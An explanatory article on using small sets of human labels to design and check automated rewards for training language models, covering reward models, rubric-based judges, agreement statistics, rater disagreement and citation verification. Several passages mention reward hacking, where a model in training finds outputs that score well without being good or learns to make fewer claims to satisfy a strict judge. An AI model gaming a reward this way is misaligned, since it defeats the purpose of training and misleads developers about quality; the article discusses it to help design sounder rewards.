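# When a Few Human Labels Are Enough to Design an Automated Reward, and When They Are Not

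## What it means to base an automated reward on a few human labels

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers use reinforcement learning. They let the model write answers, give each answer a score, called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward is automated when a program or another model produces it without a person looking at the output. People still label a set of examples, often only a few hundred, and developers use those labels to build the automated reward or to find out how far they can trust it. Whether so few labels are enough depends on the criterion being scored and on how developers use the labels.

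### Training against a score

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so asking it the same question 16 times usually produces 16 different answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this to train R1-Zero, a model for mathematics, coding and logic. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Each answer received a score, and the training program subtracted the average score for that question's 16 answers, then divided by their standard deviation. Training made answers with a positive result more probable and answers with a negative result less probable. For example, four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1 have results of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all the answers to a question score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

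A scorer that adds half a point to every answer does no harm, because the average also rises by half a point and the two cancel. The extra half point does harm when only some answers get it, such as long or confident ones, because those answers then come out above average and the model learns to write more of them.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and needed 512 scores per step, or about 5.3 million scores in total. A person scoring one answer a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need about thirty years to produce that many. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one preference label at a dollar or more from a human, sometimes above ten dollars, and under a cent from a model. Even at a dollar per score, human scoring for this one run would have cost over five million dollars.

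Timing is the harder obstacle. People cannot score the answers in advance because the model writes them during training, and the next training step cannot start until the answers have been scored. Human labelling is too slow to keep up. In Lambert's example, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. So people label a sample, and an automated reward extends their judgement to the rest. If a run of R1-Zero's size were based on only 500 human labels, there would be more than ten thousand scores for each label.

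### Three kinds of automated reward

**Reward models.** A reward model learns from human preferences to score any output. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual process: people rank outputs, the developers combine the rankings where several people saw the same output, a model learns to predict the result, and its predictions serve as the reward. The training data typically consist of preference pairs, each with two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the better one. Because the label is relative, the model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong, as Lambert points out.

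Reward models need many labels. For the finished R1 model, Guo and colleagues trained one on 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and another on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The helpfulness labels came from an earlier DeepSeek model, which compared each pair four times. According to *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), reward models at OpenAI are based on millions of human judgements. Reward models are attractive because nobody has to write down what a good answer is, but as a result nobody knows exactly what the model has learned. Sodhi and colleagues searched for written criteria that would reproduce the scores of a reward model for web pages, and found that the model put layout and content ahead of function. In their example, it scored the better-looking of two pages higher even though some of that page's buttons were broken.

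Developers used small sets of hand-made labels in this work from early on. Coyne recounts that in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues gave their raters instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 tended to turn away raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Gold labels are human judgements that developers treat as correct for the purpose at hand. These projects used a few of them to guide a large human workforce, and developers now use them to guide a model.

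**Judges with a rubric.** A judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person, and a rubric is the written list of criteria it applies. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its ten items are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and others are principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. Developers often give the criteria weights. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the weights in HealthBench, a set of health questions with a rubric for each. Criteria for things the answer should contain have positive weights, criteria for things it should not contain have negative weights, and the weighted verdicts are combined into one normalised score. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last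 criteria would get 7 out of 10.

Judging in this way is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on part of a set of 402 prompts, with about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt and eight answers per prompt at each step. Over fifty steps, the judge gave some 95,000 verdicts on almost 13,000 answers and cost about $12. The human effort went into the nearly 3,000 criteria that experts had curated beforehand.

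**Programs that check an answer.** For R1-Zero, a program compared the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against prepared tests. People supply the solution or tests once, and after that nobody has to label the model's answers. Guo and colleagues chose not to use reward models for these tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. A program that checks whether a number matches is hard to game, but it can't grade an essay.

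*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later model family from the same company, describes all three approaches. Rules and tests score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, developers have traditionally trained a reward model on extensive human annotation. DeepSeek replaced that reward model with a judge guided by rubrics, and reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Other developers can't plan from the phrase "a minimal set", and the number of labels they need depends on what the labels have to do.

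### Fitting, tuning and checking

Fitting a model means adjusting its numerical parameters until its scores match the labels. A reward model may have billions of parameters, and it has to learn the whole criterion from the labels, including how to apply it to prompts that no rater saw. This is why fitting one takes tens of thousands of labeled pairs.

Tuning means choosing among a limited number of settings: the wording of the judge's instructions, the examples in them, the score above which an answer passes, or which model to use as the judge. The judge can already process text and roughly apply terms like "supported" or "polite", so the labels are needed only to correct it. *AutoRefine* (2026) uses 125 to 127 labelled code changes to tune judges of computer code. In each of at most five rounds, a language model reviews every case in which the judge and the label differ and proposes edits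 to the instructions.

Tuning a judge on very few labels has unpredictable results. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) reports an experiment that added five labelled examples per criterion to the instructions of four small judges and measured the effect on 44 cases. Three judges improved, by 5.1 to 11.8 percentage points. The fourth changed by only −0.2 points overall, but its agreement rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another.

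Checking means estimating how often the finished reward matches human judgement. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how precise the estimate must be (a later section gives the formulas) and hardly at all on the size of the judge. A few hundred labels can therefore be plenty to check a reward even when they are far too few to fit one.

Labels used to fit or tune a reward are no longer good evidence of how well it works. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a judge's instructions on the same 100 labels, and each version would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. With only 100 items, each version's score will typically differ from 80% by about four points through chance. If the versions err independently, the best of the twenty will score about 87%, and the developer will choose that version and report that score. In practice the versions share many of their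 errors, so the inflation is smaller, but choosing the highest score still biases the reported result upward.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 model outputs for faithfulness to the input data, then revised the instructions for a DeepSeek judge until it agreed more closely with those labels. They also labelled 108 other outputs, which they kept out of the tuning. DeepSeek's agreement fell from 0.555 on the tuning labels to 0.350 on the held-out ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kimi K3, a judge whose mistakes had not informed the revisions, stayed at 0.71 with the same instructions. Some of DeepSeek's drop may be luck, since 108 is a small sample, but the researchers could not have detected the drop without those held-out labels.

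A developer has to divide a limited number of human labels between tuning a judge and testing it. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) calls the design of a panel of judges "a finite-label accounting problem", since each extra judge uses up labels for fitting and for validation. Even with a single judge, a developer who has 400 labels and uses 300 for tuning has 100 left to test whether the tuning worked.

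### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure of a judge is the agreement rate, the share of items on which it gives the same label as a person. The same measure works for two people, and it can flatter both. Take two raters who each look at the same 100 outputs, where each calls 90 of them acceptable:

| | Rater B: acceptable | Rater B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
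| Rater A: unacceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 items, a rate of 0.90. Now suppose that both had labelled without reading anything and had merely said "acceptable" nine times in ten. Both would say "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree on 0.82 by chance. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve:

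kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which outputs were unacceptable. At least one rater objected to 15 outputs, but both objected to only five of them. If each rater had called half the outputs acceptable and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

A judge that accepts everything would agree with rater A on 90 of the 100 items and get a kappa of zero. *AutoRefine* uses Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that computes chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels. In that paper, a judge that always gives the more common verdict scores −0.08. Working judges can also have similar agreement rates but different kappas. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, two judges agreed with each other on 91.6% of responses, with a kappa of 0.76, while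 one of them agreed with a human rater on 91.4%, with a kappa of 0.83.

Kappa does not show which way a judge errs. A guide by Orosz and Husain, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), recommends measuring this with two rates, the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If rater A's labels in the table are the gold labels and B is the judge, B accepts 85 of 90 good outputs but rejects only 5 of 10 bad ones. The second rate is the worrying one for a reward, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including bad outputs that the judge accepts.

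No fixed kappa counts as good enough, either. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested a judge on whether chatbots held their position or gave in under pressure. On 30 items that two people had both labelled, the judge's kappa with the human raters was between 0.405 and 0.469. Those values are low, but the two people's kappa with each other was only 0.395. All of these figures are rough because they come from 30 items. The judge apparently agreed with a person about as well as a second person did, and the gold labels were less reliable than the word "gold" implies.

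### Two criteria, and what to ask of them

Two criteria will serve as examples from here on. The first is "every factual claim is supported by the cited source". To label a reply, a rater lists its claims and checks each cited source for a supporting passage. The reply fails if any claim is unsupported. Developers already train on a similar criterion. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the reward for models that write research reports includes both a rubric score and a claim-by-claim measure of citation quality.

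The second criterion is "the reply on a political dispute is fair". A rater might weigh how much room each side gets, whether the wording is loaded, what the reply leaves out, and whether it should correct one side's factual error more firmly than the other's. It is also less clear what makes a label correct. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. The citation criterion concerns a fact that raters can check in the text, but for fairness the developers have to decide whose judgement they want before they can call any label correct.

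Four questions help determine whether a few hundred labels can support a reward for either criterion. The first is whether the criteria are stable. The developers may revise their idea of fairness next month. The model will also change as it trains, so labels on its old answers may be of little use in judging its new ones.

Some disagreement among raters comes from slips and vague instructions, and some would remain among informed people who had read the same instructions carefully. An agreement rate does not separate these two kinds of disagreement.

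Some judgements are easier to split into checkable claims than others. The citation criterion is almost a list of such claims already. For fairness, a grader can count the words given to each side, but a reply could pass every such count and still seem slanted to most readers.

It also matters how hard the reward will be optimised. When a judge only picks the better of two finished models, their outputs have not been optimised against it. During training, the model adapts to the judge's mistakes, and it has longer to do so in 10,400 steps than in 50. In the final 1,700-step stage of training DeepSeek's R1, Guo and colleagues used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 steps, because they had found that more steps with it could lead to reward hacking.

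## Finding out how much raters disagree and why

Suppose ten people read a reply about rent control and six of them call it fair. Of the other four, one may have skimmed it. Another may have taken "fair" to mean equal space for each side, when the developers meant equal accuracy. The reply may cite a statistic without its source, so nobody can tell whether it favours one side. Some of the ten may have read everything carefully and hold different views of what fairness requires. Any of these causes could produce the same count, but their remedies differ. Training helps with skimming and a clearer guideline helps with confusion, but neither removes a difference in values.

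A pilot on about a hundred items can separate most of these causes before the developers pay for their main set of labels.

### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement between raters can carry information about the item, although people who build labelled datasets have usually treated it as a defect. In their experiments, crowdworkers read sentences about medicine and chose the relation that each sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on another sentence, which reported that people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus while antibiotics were in short supply. That sentence only hints at what antibiotics do. If each sentence had received only one label, the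 two would have looked equally clear.

Aroyo and Welty also distrusted the usual response to disagreement, which is to write a more detailed guideline. They cited a 2002 guideline for labelling relations in text that took more than a year to write and required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going elsewhere to escape the chaos in the capital counts as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree on a label that many readers would call wrong, which Aroyo and Welty called "perfuming the agreement scores".

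Raters can also agree because they all misread an instruction in the same way, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026). One researcher they interviewed had worked on labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team raised its agreement by judging longer passages, but it then counted a stereotype only once even if it came up three times in an exchange. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and describe a "consensus trap" in which the field still treats human disagreement as technical noise.

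### Whose judgement the raters supply

What a disagreement between raters means depends on which of Coyne's three roles they have. Raters who extend the designers' judgement try to answer as the designers would. If they disagree, either someone has misjudged what the designers would say or the designers haven't decided, and the designers can settle it by answering the question themselves. The designers can also test raters against gold labels they wrote themselves, and a high kappa among the raters suggests that the guideline gives them a single standard.

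Raters may instead give evidence about a fact, such as whether a cited source contains a claim. There is still one right answer, but the designers can't overrule the raters just because they would prefer a different one. If two raters disagree, one of them is wrong. Independent raters who keep agreeing are probably right, so agreement statistics make sense here too.

Agreement statistics such as kappa stop making sense when raters give evidence about a community's views. Suppose the question is whether users would find a reply offensive, and 70% of users would say yes for every reply in the set. Two randomly chosen users would then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of the replies. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.58, so kappa is zero even if the sample of raters represents the community perfectly. If a developer kept rewriting the guideline until kappa rose, the labels would no longer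 show how much the community disagrees.

When raters have the authority to decide a question, as a legislature does, disagreement among them is a divided vote. Coyne holds that raters can have this authority only if the developers select them at random or as a representative group and agree to be bound by the result. Kappa measures how divided they are, but their decision stands even when the vote is close. Removing raters who disagree with the designers would amount to changing who gets to vote.

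Some disagreement arises because developers never choose a role for raters. InstructGPT's developers told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that a rater could read this as a question about the company's standards, the public's or the rater's own, and suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement common in this field. The wording of the question can set the role. Raters who answer "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" are giving evidence about a community. If they are asked whether the system should be able to produce an output, they are making a decision.

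For factual accuracy, Coyne recommends treating raters as evidence about facts, which fits the citation criterion. For political controversies, he recommends giving raters authority. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists, he also allows extension, so a company could write its own definition of fairness and have raters apply it. The company could then claim that its model meets that definition, but not that the public considers the model fair.

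### What a majority of three can recover

Developers often collect three labels per item and keep the majority label. If a share p of the relevant population would choose a label, and the raters are independent draws from that population, then the majority of three chooses it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case in which all three choose it, and the second the three ways in which exactly two do.

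| Share of people who hold the view | Majority of three recovers it | Three raters split 2–1 | Raters needed to recover it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 27% | 3 |
| 75% | 84% | 56% | 9 |
| 60% | 65% | 72% | about 65 |
| 55% | 57% | 74% | about 270 |

Three raters are plenty when 90% of people would give an item the same label. When only 60% would, three raters add little, because their majority label matches the most common answer about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single rater. In a set of 500 items that all divide people 60 to 40, majority labels from three raters would give the minority's answer on about 175. A second panel of three would reproduce the first panel's label on only 54% of the items.

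A 2–1 split is also weak evidence of how much people disagree about any one item. Three raters split on more than a quarter of items where 90% of people agree, and they are unanimous on 28% of items where people divide 60 to 40.

The same formula applies to factual questions if p is the probability that a rater is right. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, and Coyne accepts it as a defence of single labels for objective questions. The calculation assumes that raters err independently. When an ambiguous rule leads most raters to the same wrong answer, adding raters makes a majority for that answer more likely.

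Using 270 raters on each of 500 items would take 135,000 judgements, and for a question about community views, the majority label still wouldn't show how close the vote was. Recording the share of raters who chose each answer is usually better. If the true share for an answer is 60%, the standard error of the estimate is 28 percentage points with three raters, 11 with twenty and about 5 with a hundred. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall distribution of answers settled at 15 to 20 raters per sentence in their task. That many raters is reasonable for describing a set of items, but gives only a rough estimate for any single item.

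### The first round of the pilot

For the fairness criterion, a developer might take 100 replies and 12 raters, six who lean left and six who lean right. Every rater labels every reply without seeing the others' labels, explains each label in one sentence, and may answer that the reply does not give enough information. The developer hides some replies whose label is obvious among the rest, and shows some replies again a few weeks later.

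These precautions catch careless work, and timing can too. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study of chatbot safety, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The median time was two minutes per conversation. The researchers looked for people who often took less than half, a third or a quarter of that time, or who gave every conversation the same label, and removed 19 of the 123.

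Repeated items also show how much disagreement could come from accidental errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. On 450 hidden items with clear answers, the raters were right 98.3% of the time on average. On 96 comments they saw twice, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. Yet a comment's three raters disagreed on 34.1% of the final dataset, with a kappa of 0.53.

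Slips alone would not produce that many splits. Suppose each rater has a settled answer to every comment and departs from it by accident with probability e. Two labels by the same rater then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 6.6% gives an e of about 3.4%. Three raters with identical settled answers would then split on 1 − (1 − e)³ − e³, or about 10% of comments. The other 24 percentage points need a different explanation. The estimate is rough, since 96 repeats are few and people probably slip more on borderline comments, but the gap between 10% and 34% is wide. Few projects could make this calculation. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported whether raters agreed with themselves.

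Recruiting the wrong raters is another risk. In their first pilot round, Bazaid and Zubiaga required only that raters live in the right country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. For later rounds, they also required the matching nationality and country of birth. Those requirements make sense when the aim is to learn how one community judges sexism, but it would not make sense to exclude people because their labels differ.

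### Sorting the splits by cause

After the first round, the developer reads the replies that raters disagreed on, along with their explanations. Harvey and colleagues distinguish four causes of disagreement: annotators who did not follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, items that lack necessary information, and judgements that depend on personal values. Each cause shows up differently in the pilot.

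| Cause | Sign in the pilot | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater misses obvious items, contradicts earlier labels or rejects their own explanation on rereading | Retrain or replace the rater |
| Unclear instructions | Careful raters explain their labels by different readings of the same rule | Rewrite the rule and test it on new items |
| Ambiguous item | Raters of every group are unsure, or change their answers | Add the missing context, drop the item or record the split |
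| Differing values | Raters are consistent, rely on the same passages and split the same way on item after item | Decide whose judgement counts |

Mistaking one cause of disagreement for another can do harm. Harvey and colleagues describe research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although the instructions or the items were more likely the cause of disagreement on that scale. When raters disagree because their values differ, Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions. This suits a designer who wants one standard applied, but it would defeat the purpose of a survey of what the community thinks.

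On a graded scale, the size of the gap between raters' labels is also useful. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats labels in neighbouring grades as minor disagreements about a boundary, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 deserves less attention than one between 1 and 5.

Asking raters to mark the words that decided their label helps rule out misreading as the cause of disagreement. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used such marks from HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 950 test posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Pairs of raters who disagreed about these 405 posts had marked largely the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with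 0.57 for pairs who agreed. Some pairs had marked identical words but chosen different labels.

Careless reading therefore probably doesn't explain most of these splits, and Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that the raters had different thresholds for hatred. But raters given a vague definition would also mark the same words and then guess whether the post was hateful or only offensive. With three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, nobody can tell differences in values from gaps in the instructions. In the other 57% of the split posts, at least one rater had chosen "normal", so not all the disagreement was about where offence becomes hatred.

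### A better guideline and a second look

A sceptic could argue that most disagreement is error that clearer instructions and more careful raters would remove, and there is good evidence for part of this. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, under different instructions for each group. The kappa in the table is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

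| Instructions | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not reduce disagreement. With the detailed guideline, the share of posts on which two raters disagreed fell from 27.5% to 6.3%. This is a success for a company that wants raters to apply its own content rules, but it does not show that the first group made mistakes. Those raters answered a question about their personal feelings, and most presumably answered it correctly.

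A second round tests for error more directly, because raters can withdraw their own labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators could give more than one label and explained each in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it.

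In one pair, the first sentence put the price of newspaper preprints at perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second put it at up to $5. One annotator had answered that the second sentence follows from the first, but all four later rejected that answer. Another had answered that the sentences contradict each other, because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator later rejected this answer too, but two others accepted it. All four accepted the remaining answer, that the second sentence could be true or false, because a low price doesn't determine the highest one.

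Chance-corrected agreement was 0.35 in the first round and rose to 0.50 once the researchers dropped labels whose annotators had rejected their own explanations. On 37.6% of the items, at least one label was no longer defended by anyone who had given it. Error was therefore common, even though the annotators were trained students of computational linguistics. But the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so about two-thirds of the variation beyond one label per item remained.

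When the researchers kept only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, agreement rose further, to 0.69, and an average of 1.28 labels per item remained. Part of that rise was inevitable, because dropping unpopular labels increases agreement. The researchers had also drawn their items from a collection chosen for disagreement, so less disagreement may remain after filtering ordinary data.

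The evidence for expert raters is mixed. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, and overall they were about as accurate as the crowd. The experts also tended to mark a relation because they knew it was true, even when the sentence did not express it. An expert applying the citation criterion may make the same mistake and pass a true claim that the cited source does not support. A later section compares expert and crowd labels at Google Ads.

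In the second round of the fairness pilot, each rater first rereads their own explanation and three others from the first round, which shows how many labels were slips. The raters then apply the revised guideline to new replies, because better agreement on the old ones might only mean that they remember the discussion. The annotators in VariErr needed about five minutes per item to label and reread. At that pace, 12 raters and 100 replies take about 100 hours of work, not counting the new replies.

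### Testing whether the remaining splits follow groups

If the raters still disagree after the second round, the developer checks whether people on the same political side agree with each other more than with people on the other side. With six raters on each side, 30 of the 66 possible pairs share a side. Suppose that pairs on the same side agree on 85% of the replies and pairs on opposite sides agree on 70%. To find out whether chance could produce such a gap, the developer divides the same 12 people into two groups of six in each of the 462 possible ways and computes the gap each time. If the political division gives the largest gap, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 462.

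The test needs enough raters on each side. With three per side, there are only ten ways to divide them into two equal groups, so even a perfect split along political lines would happen by chance one time in ten. With four per side there are 35, which is enough to meet the usual 5% threshold. Three raters in total, as in HateXplain, are too few to show a group pattern on their own.

A gap found in this way may have several causes, such as one side being stricter or one side's raters being more consistent with each other. In DICES, which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did when agreement was corrected for chance, but white raters agreed most when it was measured as the share of raters who chose their group's most popular answer. The groups were also small, with 13 to 25 people each.

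Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe a more general test for data in which raters judge each other's labels, as in VariErr. Their model estimates the chance that one rater accepts another's label on an item from five parts:

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + labeller + judge + item + pair of labeller and judge

The labeller term captures people whose labels often fail to convince others, and the judge term captures people who are hard to convince. The item term captures sentences that confuse everybody. The pair term is large when certain people regularly accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, which suggests that the raters fall into camps. If items account for most of the variation, the raters are probably aiming at one shared answer and sometimes missing it. A single gold label misrepresents the raters if most of the variation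 comes from labellers and pairs.

The definition of an error can change whether the variation appears to come from the items or the annotators. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus label in VariErr as errors, the log-odds of an error varied much more across items (standard deviation 0.74) than across annotators (0.30). When they instead counted cases where annotators later rejected their own labels, almost all the variation was across annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 across items). Both annotator figures are uncertain because there were only four annotators.

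Experts as a group can also disagree with the crowd. In DICES, Google's trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Whether this means that the crowd missed many unsafe conversations or that the experts are stricter than the public depends on whether the company wants its raters to extend its own judgement or to show what the public considers unsafe. Collecting more labels would not settle that question.

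### Soft labels

When the remaining disagreement is genuine, a developer can keep it in the data as a soft label, which is the distribution of the raters' answers. If two of three raters call a comment sexist, its soft label is 0.67, while its majority label is "sexist". The developer can then train a model to predict that share. A later section covers rewards that preserve disagreement, which need more than soft labels.

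Soft labels have had modest results. Muhumuza and colleagues trained small language models on HateXplain and measured how often they matched the majority label. A model trained on majority labels did so on 80% of the posts where raters were unanimous and 58% of those where they split. Training on soft labels barely changed either figure. A third model, which predicted each rater's label separately and averaged the predictions, matched the majority label on 83% of unanimous posts and 55% of split ones.

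Part of that gap probably comes from the labels. On closely divided items, a second panel of three people would often contradict the first, so no model could match the first panel reliably. The more useful result is that models trained on the raters' disagreement were less confident when they were wrong about posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive. The model trained on majority labels gave its wrong answers on these posts an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate predictions for each rater.

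Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how far each model's predicted share of "sexist" votes was from the real share, separately for split and unanimous comments. They compared training on vote shares (soft labels) with training on majority labels, using two models and four test sets. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the real share on split comments in seven of the eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six, because a model trained on shares makes fewer predictions near 0 or 1. Averaged over the three single-dialect test sets, soft labels reduced the error only from about 25 to 24 percentage points.

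The models were also poor at predicting which comments divide people. Given a random pair of comments, one split and one unanimous, the best model ranked the split one as more contested 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple model based on word frequencies reached up to 60%. A developer who wants to know where people disagree about new material therefore still has to show a sample of it to several people.

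## Splitting a criterion into claims that can be checked

Two raters who disagree about whether a long answer is well sourced may agree about nine of its ten claims. A single label for the whole answer doesn't show where they disagree. Developers can split the criterion into yes/no statements, such as "this link opens" or "this page supports this sentence", and check each one by the simplest method that works: a program, a source lookup or a judge. People then only need to label the statements the automatic methods might get wrong.

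Some tasks hardly need a judge after the split. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checks reference-list entries field by field. Text matching settled 94.1% of the fields, and a judge labelled the rest. A person agreed with the judge on 80.4% of a sample of 521 judge-labelled fields (kappa 0.67). Many papers have different identifiers for the preprint and the published version, and the judge graded these mismatches more strictly than the person did.

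### From an answer to a score

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, split the citation criterion into three checks: whether the link opens, whether the page is relevant to the claim, and whether the page supports the claim. They tested judges on a report covering 25 topics, after planting errors in about 60% of its claims. One false claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cited an online calculus textbook. The link opens and the page covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so the claim fails the third check.

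Suppose a short answer contains that claim and four others:

| Claim in the answer | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook Taylor published the series in 1715 | yes | yes | yes |
| A Taylor series is a finite sum of terms | yes | yes | no |
| A Taylor series centred at zero is a Maclaurin series | yes | yes | yes |
| The series for eˣ converges for every x | yes | yes | yes |
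| Pocket calculators use the series to compute sines | no source | – | – |

If every claim must have support, this answer scores 0, but a fraction would give it partial credit. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes two fractions that are common in tests of research reports. Citation recall is the share of claims that their sources fully support, here 3/5 = 0.60. Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support their claims, here 3/4 = 0.75.

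A report consisting of one safe, well-sourced sentence scores 1.0 on both fractions, so a model could raise its score by saying less. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues study therefore averages these fractions with measures of how much of the necessary content the report covers and what share of its paragraphs address the question.

A program can open the links without human labels. Splitting the answer into claims needs a human check on a sample, because a splitter that misses a false claim raises the score. Relevance and support need gold labels, because a judge decides both and makes mistakes. The last step, combining the results, requires deciding whether one unsupported claim in five is tolerable, which labels on single claims can't settle.

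### How strict the judge is

The test by Leung and colleagues contains 624 pairs of a claim and a source, with two questions to judge for each pair. Six models proposed the gold labels, and a person reviewed all 1,248 labels and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. The researchers then compared eight judges with these labels. The judges were good at catching planted errors, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest ones and nearly all the claims that stated the opposite of the truth. Their more common mistake was to reject good citations, which happened with 18% to 47% of supported claims, depending on the judge. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but more expensive judges were not reliably better.

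An all-or-nothing rule magnifies this strictness. If a judge wrongly rejects 18% of supported claims, independently of each other, an answer with ten supported claims passes only about 0.82¹⁰ = 14% of the time. A model trained on that reward would learn to make fewer claims. With citation recall, the same judge would lower the scores of good answers roughly in proportion, and the centring and scaling in training would cancel much of the effect.

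Judges also make a substantial number of mistakes on ordinary text. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled each of 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful to the source document or not. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, and the least accurate on up to 29%.

Differences in strictness between verifiers can change a published result several-fold. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, gave the same AI-written answers to five automatic verifiers. The share of citations the verifiers judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 claims with human labels, the most lenient verifier accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted 46% and caught 92%. The verifiers mostly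 agreed on which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, the chance that another flagged it too averaged less than a third.

Goo and colleagues use gold labels to set the strictness. Their verifier gives each citation a support score, and they sort the scores of n citations that people have labelled unsupported. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, they flag every new citation that scores no higher than the k-th lowest, where

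k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 unsupported examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. It does not limit how many good citations the rule will flag. All 99 examples have to be unsupported citations, so if only one in ten citations is unsupported, people would have to label about 990 at random to find them.

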